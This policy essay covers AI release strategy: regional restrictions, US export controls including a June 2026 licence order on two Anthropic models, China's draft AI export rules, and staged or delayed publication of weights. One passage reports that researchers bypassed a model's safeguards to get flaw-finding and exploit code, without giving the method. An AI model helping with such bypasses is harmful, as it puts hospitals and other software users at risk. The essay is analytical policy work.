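Even a large difference wouldn't necessarily favour restriction. Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages it does not support, and a local university may know far better than Meta what a dangerous answer looks like in its own language. Publishing the weights lets the university adapt the model, though doing so may weaken the safeguards. Where nobody has the skill or money to adapt the model, a hosted version with stricter filters for that language would be safer. Those filters should apply wherever the user is, since people also use Swahili, for example, outside East Africa.

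A host could similarly tighten its filters on statements falsely attributed to candidates during a country's election campaign, then relax them afterwards. Applying the tighter filters only to users inside the country would not affect influence operations run from abroad, so the host would do better to restrict requests about that election from users everywhere.

Meta's Llama 4 policy prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure in any country, and Meta confirms that even an operator certified under German security law gets no exception. The ban is simple to state, but it shuts out well-run grids along with badly run ones. A rule that accounted for local risk would distinguish between them, though Meta would then have to judge the competence of electricity companies all over the world.

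### An ally with strict laws and weak defences

A hypothetical American developer has a hosted model that is excellent at finding software flaws, much like Mythos 5. It has to decide whether and how to release the model in an EU country that has demanding regulators, poorly protected hospitals and good relations with the United States.

If a developer's only concern is keeping the capability from rivals, it should serve an allied country, since a stronger ally is an advantage. It would refuse local firms that rival states control, and it would not publish the weights, because those would reach the rivals too. This assumes that everyone agrees on who the rivals are. Axios describes the Trump administration as treating Europe as both an indispensable partner and a competitor, and as trusting allies only in some cases. A government that sees an ally mainly as a competitor will use the same argument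 to withhold the model from it.

Local law is a reason to delay a release until regulators are satisfied, but the length of the delay may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. Based on the GovAI data, a harmless video assistant trained on Europeans' posts could well take longer to reach the market than a text model that writes attacks on hospital software.

Protecting the hospitals calls for yet another timetable. Their security teams should get the model at once, and the public should get a version with safeguards. The developer should withhold the weights at least until the hospitals have repaired the flaws the model finds. Making the entire country wait a long time would be the worst option. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, cites the accounting firm PwC's observation that the time between a model's release and its use in attacks shrank dramatically during 2025. GovAI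 found that the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the United States. A similar delay for a defensive tool would leave the hospitals exposed for more than two months to attackers with a comparable tool.

An AI company can more easily meet both the legal and the defensive timetables if it releases a model to hospitals and consumers separately. Software developers in the EU got Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans, although the consumer website opened there later. A hospital's security team could likewise start using a model while regulators were still examining the public product. This would not help if the regulators objected to how the company trained the model, because hospitals and consumers would be using the same weights.

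Denial is harder to reconcile with the other two reasons, since a foreign government may make the decision. In early July 2026, the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and in the meantime had a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies had delayed or withheld in the EU in the first five months of the year. It concluded that American national security concerns might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

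## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order

The United States restricts foreign access to AI on security grounds mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before an item goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are designed for items that somebody sends across a border or hands to a foreigner. They fit hosted models badly, because people abroad can use a hosted model while its weights stay in an American data centre.

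### The Diffusion Rule and its repeal

The US Commerce Department first tried to control model weights in January 2025, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to the list of controlled items, under entry 4E091. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the rule as requiring a licence to export or re-export those weights, or to transfer them within a foreign country.

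Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary limited the new control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company could therefore post a model for anyone to download without a licence, but might need one to copy a private model to a rented server in Brazil. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of a file once it is published.

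The entry also did not restrict ordinary use of a hosted model. It affected cloud companies mainly through a warning sign in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which directed them to look closely at foreign customers who wanted help training a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Commerce stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in place, and according to Pillsbury, a law firm, companies have to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

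The formal repeal came 18 months later, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal attracted little notice because the new rule is mainly about the remote use of advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) covers only that subject.

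The US export control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, but export law can still apply to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a controlled release of technology. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for an item that is on no list, and Commerce used this power in June 2026.

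### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for advanced models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The June 12 letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to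 comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models | The public | A small group of vetted defenders |
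| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign person | No users | No users |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of trusted partners | No users | The listed US organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models | No users until the next day | The listed US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

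The June 26 exemption suggests that nationality was not a very useful test. Lutnick listed organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement. An Indian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, even though an American at an unlisted company still could not. For the more dangerous model, the government had in effect replaced a citizenship rule with vetted access. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, without any export order.

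Lutnick's letter of June 30 ended the restrictions in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

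### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

Anthropic disputes that the Amazon report showed anything alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless security work as a safety margin, and it argues that the Amazon researchers only got the model to do work within that margin. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

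Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. The press had traced the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body.

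The government's case is hard to assess without that evaluation. Anthropic has an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but comparing Fable 5 with what attackers already have is the right kind of evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The possibility that a minor bypass would lead to a serious one might justify the order. Anyone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have had Mythos 5, one of the best hacking tools in the world. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be protected against every bypass. But this worry does not depend on nationality, and it applies to every strong model with removable safeguards.

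The remedy in the settlement also applied to all users, not only foreigners. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before.

### From a letter to an export

An "is informed" letter is a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, and they sometimes precede a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They are quick to issue, and Kessler told the committee that they don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A letter normally concerns specific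 customers, but this one covered every foreigner.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.22), under which BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the law firm considers it unprecedented to use the provision against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could argue that a user in Norway might pass access on to a Chinese agency, though a user in Ohio might do the same.

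The other provision, 50 USC 4817, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies such a technology. Kessler later acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place, and said that none was necessary for an "is informed" letter. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817.

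Even if both provisions apply, a licence requirement for exports has no effect unless there is an export. Exporting usually means sending an item out of the country, and Fable 5's weights stayed where they were. To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the concept of a deemed export. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a company in Texas that shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa has exported the design to Brazil.

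The dispute therefore depends on what counts as a "release". When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because it reveals nothing about the technology. A user of Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Some of Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights, so the case for calling their access a release is much stronger.

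In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown argues that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, also suggests that BIS lacks authority over remote access. The bill would grant that authority, which Congress would not need to do if BIS already had it. This argument is weaker, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing powers.

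It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The Diffusion Rule covered weights, while Lutnick's letter covered the model. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter does not identify any item for which people would need Claude.

### The argument from distillation

Commerce's best reply is that a model's abilities can leave the country through distillation even if its weights don't. A foreign laboratory that distils a hosted model gains much of what the controls are supposed to protect. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories extract abilities from its models in this way.

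Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, a version that people mostly can't read. An expert can work backwards from object code to source code, though doing so is slow and difficult, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

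The comparison works well for ordinary users, who will never collect enough answers to train a model, but less well for a company that opens thousands of accounts to copy one. Such a company obtains a large part of the technology's value, though how large a part is disputed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenAI's Dean Ball, who doubts that distillation can explain the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

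Even on Commerce's own theory, the order was poorly targeted. A control meant to stop distillation would target enormous volumes of automated requests, whoever sent them, and would cover every American model worth copying. Lutnick's letter instead restricted access by nationality, barring Canadians, for example, from sending any requests while setting no limit on Americans beyond Anthropic's own.

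Two other legal routes don't depend on the word "release", but neither fits the June order well. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The user clearly receives the answer, so there is a transfer, but Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, not for particular answers. The Treasury's sanctions, which already prohibit some cloud services to Russia, cover services more clearly than the export regulations do. However, the statute behind them forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which might well include what a chatbot writes.

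### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also made the "informational materials" argument.

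Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The court never decided it, so Commerce kept a legal theory that no judge had tested. This could easily happen again, because a short order can do considerable damage and still end before a court rules on it.

Besides a legal citation, the House members had asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, whether Commerce had held them all to one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick approved the trusted partners. Kessler's testimony in July addressed the missing interagency review but gave no general standard. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. Developers will probably not regard the voluntary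 scheme as optional after he told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of it.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary list entry specifying the technical abilities of concern, so that every developer would know which models were covered. The entry could still apply only to foreigners, but it would treat equally capable models alike.

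### Why published weights are mostly exempt

The export regulations do not apply to information that is public. Under 15 CFR 734.7, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. Downloadable weights mostly fit this description. Weights released under a licence with unusual conditions, such as Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans, may fit it less well.

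According to the Harvard Law Review, the same section gives Anthropic a plausible defence, because anyone eligible for an account could use Fable 5. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other possible defence, that users never receive the model's technology. If they don't receive it, opening the service to millions of them has not published it. A lawyer can offer both arguments as alternatives, but a court is unlikely to accept both.

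From a government's point of view, the exemption is perverse because it makes American export law strongest against the form of release that is already easiest to supervise. The June order restricted two models whose developer could monitor every account and shut the service down, while anyone could keep downloading Kimi K2.7, which had reproduced the disputed results. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on June 9, Commerce would have had very little left to control by June 12.

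The exemption is clearest for files that are already online. If Commerce instead learned of a dangerous open-weight model a week before its release and told the developer to get a licence first, the government would be restraining a publication before it happened. American courts treat such restraints with particular suspicion under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require its author to get an export licence before posting it. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but the reasoning is still useful. Weights are much further from ordinary speech than source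 code is, because a training process produces them and no one can read them as text. But researchers study, alter and republish weights, and a ban on posting them would stop some scientific communication.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) regards it as unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In American law, those protections usually include precise criteria and a prompt decision that the applicant can challenge in court. The June order had none of them. Including them seems sensible for practical reasons too, because they would benefit a developer with a harmless model whether or not its weights are speech.

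### China's draft controls

China may impose its own limits on the open models that American controls do not cover. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Uren thought it natural for Beijing to become uneasy as models become more capable, because users can quickly remove their safeguards. The companies had a commercial reason to keep publishing their models. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" to get people to use Chinese models.

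On October 16, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. They were concerned about misuse as well as rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they wanted to prevent the spread of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would ban exports of these systems but only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

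Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the criteria for large models as described by an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The repealed American rule used the same computation threshold. The last criterion depends on how other models perform, so a restricted model could become freely exportable because others overtake it. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit.

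Some export controls depend on a system's training data or purpose. China would ban the export of models trained on what it calls "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work. It would restrict the export of models trained on "important data".

The ministries took the opposite view from Lutnick on hosted access. In 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), the commerce ministry explains that an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app does not count as an export, but installing the model on servers abroad does. A Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

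The draft also covers publication, which the American rule exempted. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry says that releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as the company applies. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

| Activity | US Diffusion Rule, 2025 | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
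| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreigner uses the hosted model | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| The developer copies private weights to a server abroad | Licence for the largest models, with exceptions | Licence | Licence for restricted models, automatic in lower-risk cases |
| The developer publishes new weights | No licence | Not tested, since both models were closed | Automatic licence for open-source release |

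The Chinese version is better suited to how models spread. It leaves alone hosted access, which the developer still controls, and gives the government a say just before the weights are published, the last point at which anyone can stop their spread. It doesn't single out any country, and a rule on published weights could hardly do so.

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on October 16, before the ministries finalized the rules. The public could comment until November 15. By October 22, the CCTV-linked account had reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received the right to release models as open source and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

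So far, the draft looks more like a licensing requirement than a ban. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets it as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply of models if it wanted to. Licences would stay automatic only as long as officials chose to keep them that way. Officials could delay approval of a powerful model without passing a new law, and users abroad would keep the older weights they already had but wait indefinitely for new ones.

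## The case for releasing in stages and delaying weights

Export controls lose most of their force once weights are public, but a developer still chooses when to publish them. OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to use that choice in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, so it published four versions over nine months, smallest first. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

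| 2019 | Version published | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

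OpenAI did not plan everything in the table in advance. According to MIT Technology Review, it first withheld the full model, then switched in May to what it called a "staged release". Some AI researchers thought the decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI spent the time studying the model with four outside institutions, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its fake news stories. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. Staging by size can reveal a trend like this, but it would miss a dangerous ability that appeared suddenly in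 the largest model.

Detecting the model's text was harder. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest version and 74% on the largest. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it had by November was right about 95% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 that people wrote.

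OpenAI found a good way to help defenders without helping attackers. In May it published sample outputs that included text from the two versions it was still withholding, so outside researchers could start building detectors before the public could run those versions.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn some of the interest. They admit they could not easily observe skilled groups such as state hackers.

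Other developers were catching up with OpenAI. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. A student in Munich decided not to publish a replica, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Models larger than GPT-2 were public by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

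OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows that a developer can learn a lot during a delay. But it is poor evidence that delay prevents harm, because OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse at any stage.

### From smaller models to smaller audiences

As developers moved to hosted access, staged release came to mean giving the same model to more people over time. A company may start with a few selected users, or hold back features such as fine-tuning until it has seen how people use the model. This is safer in one respect than OpenAI's original method, because a host that discovers a problem can return to the previous stage. OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once it had released the weights.

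A developer can also offer hosted access before publishing the weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses the case to argue for better protection against leaks. It also estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

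AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, is a more orderly example. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the model in *Nature* in May 2024. Scientists could use it through a free website, with a daily limit and no commercial use, but could not download it. They also could not use the website to model how proteins bind to most potential drugs, which was the work Isomorphic hoped to make money from.

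More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without the code needed to check it. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November and let academics request the weights for non-commercial use. By then a start-up, Chai Discovery, had published the weights of Chai-1, which performed about as well as AlphaFold 3 on a standard test of predicting how drugs bind to proteins.

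DeepMind consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but the six-month delay that followed was mainly a compromise between scientific openness and commercial interest. A delay can therefore look like a safety measure even if it gives people little time to prepare for a danger.

### The adaptation argument

The best reason for delay is that a dangerous ability usually starts out expensive and rare before becoming cheap and common, and people can use the time in between to prepare.

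Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the interval with a simple model. Let p be a model's performance, i the money spent on computing power to train it, and f the relation between them:

p = f(i)

As chips and algorithms improve, the same money buys more performance. More people can then afford any given level of ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The biggest spenders can also train better models, which is the performance effect. So the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will be able to reproduce it later.

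The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance every nine months. At those combined rates, the cost would halve about every six and a half months. This fits the fall in the price of training one image classifier, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

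If a model costs C to train today, someone with a budget of B will have to wait roughly this long to train its equal:

wait in months = 6.5 × log₂(C / B)

A group with $1 million would have to wait about three and a half years before it could afford to train the equivalent of a $100 million model, but a company with $25 million would have to wait only 13 months. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts for language models, because the rates come from image recognition. If the company published its weights after 13 months, the smaller group wouldn't have to train anything, so the time gained by delaying a release depends on the first well-funded developer willing to publish.

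Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach forever. She compares the attempt to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where each new design needs less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the computing power needed fell.

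Toner nevertheless supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer between the first clear warning of a dangerous ability and the date when that ability is widely available. A developer can extend this buffer by publishing later, and researchers can extend it by recognising the danger sooner. Early testing is therefore valuable even if it doesn't stop a release.

The case for delay depends on someone using the time to prepare. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, she suggests DNA screening and stockpiles, which Anthropic also recommends, and vaccines that work against many strains. She presents these ideas as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

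*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. If a delay ends after the first step, people understand the danger better but are just as exposed to it.

Some dangers may also be too hard to defend against in any realistic amount of time. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In such cases they would consider restricting the spread of the ability itself. Toner worries about several threats arriving at once, and about new techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, the ability would be widespread before defenders knew they had to prepare.

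### Recent delays

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer, saying the research team had made an unexpected advance. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once it released them.

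The models came out 25 days after the second announcement, on August 5. OpenAI made sensible use of this short delay. It tested a version of the larger model that it had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results. The altered model remained below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

The US government adopted a form of staged release in the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

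The government's voluntary review of such a model lasts up to 30 days and comes before trusted partners get access. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to PPC Land. The order sets no minimum wait between the partners' access and public release. It covers only hacking, although the developers' existing agreements with CAISI also provide for testing on biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

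Unlike most release plans, the order also specifies how to use the time. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is close to what Toner recommends for cybersecurity.

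GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the rules for one existed. On June 26, OpenAI gave its most powerful version, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman reportedly told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). He said publicly that OpenAI didn't consider the process quite optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first leading American model cleared this way.

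The government finished its framework for such reviews only in August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials walked more than ten companies through the framework on August 4, and that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

| Model | What the developer delayed | Length | Main activity in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
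| GPT-2, 2019 | The largest version's weights | 9 months | Research on credibility, detection and misuse |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Code, and weights for academics | 6 months | Hosted use while DeepMind prepared the code |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | All weights | 25 days after the second postponement | Safety testing |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Public hosted access | 13 days | Government review and use by approved partners |

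Most of this work concerned the models themselves, with much less on the systems they might damage.

From this point of view, the framework's exemption for open-weight models seems odd, because publishing the weights is what ends the buffer. The exemption is partly defensible because open-weight models did not yet match the top American ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If a new ability appears first in a closed model, reviewing that model gives the earliest warning. But the government also needs to know when an open-weight model is about to make that ability common, and the exemption means there is no review at that point.

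### What should trigger the next stage

The simplest trigger is a date. Z.ai used one for GLM-5.3, planning to publish the weights after two weeks. A fixed date gives partners a deadline and leaves officials little room for favouritism. But if the repairs are late, the developer publishes anyway, and if a similar model is already public, users keep waiting for no good reason, as OpenAI's did for the last version of GPT-2. The executive order's cut from 90 days to 30 would make sense if defenders could do the necessary work in a third of the time, but nothing in the order shows that they can.

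In principle, a test result is a better guide to danger. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the largest one. But tests can miss things, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after wide release. Lawfare warns that when the standard is secret, as in the US review, a company's relations with the government may matter as much as the safety of its model.

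A test to decide when the public should get a model has to measure the defences against it as well as the model itself, for instance by checking how many hospitals have installed security repairs. If GPT-5.6 can break into a hospital's network on June 26, it will have the same ability on July 9, but the network may have changed by then.

A third option is for a developer to wait until a rival publishes an open-weight model of equal ability. Further delay would then protect little, and the developer would not have been the one to make the ability widely available. But this rule lets the least cautious developer set the date for everyone, because a rival could publish before defenders are ready and the others would follow. If all developers adopted the rule, none would publish first, even if publication had become safe.

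Equal ability is also hard to establish. Two models may score the same on programming tests even though only one is good at biology. Even a model with the same abilities as an existing one can add to the danger if it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to fine-tune. Developers also often don't know what their rivals have. Solaiman and colleagues largely couldn't find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2, because laboratories keep unpublished work private.

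These failures matter less for widening hosted access than for publishing weights. It is reasonable to set a date for widening hosted access, because the provider can reverse a mistake. Publishing weights should depend on a test of both the model and the defences, and should never become automatic on a set date. A rival's release is a good reason to repeat that test immediately, and may well change the result, but it shouldn't replace the test.

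### Whether delay only postpones the harm

Critics of delayed weight release object that the developer ends up doing the same irreversible thing a few months later. That is true of the release but not necessarily of the harm. Suppose that misuse of a model would cause harm h per month until defenders finish A months of work, after which it would cause none. If they start work at the first warning, and the developer delays the weights by T months, then:

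total harm = h × (A − T), as long as T is no greater than A

If the repairs take six months in all, a two-month delay prevents a third of the harm, because the hospitals that repair their software in those two months avoid the attacks. But if nobody starts repairs until the attacks begin, the total harm is h × A however long the delay. In that case the critics are right, and honest users also lose two months of access.

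The formula also shows why a short delay may achieve little. If a defence takes six months to prepare, a thirteen-day delay still leaves more than five months of exposure. For a biological danger that needs ten years of work, even a one-year delay leaves nine years of exposure. Pilz and colleagues propose that developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, and the case for that is strongest when defences take this long to prepare.

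### Who gains from the wait

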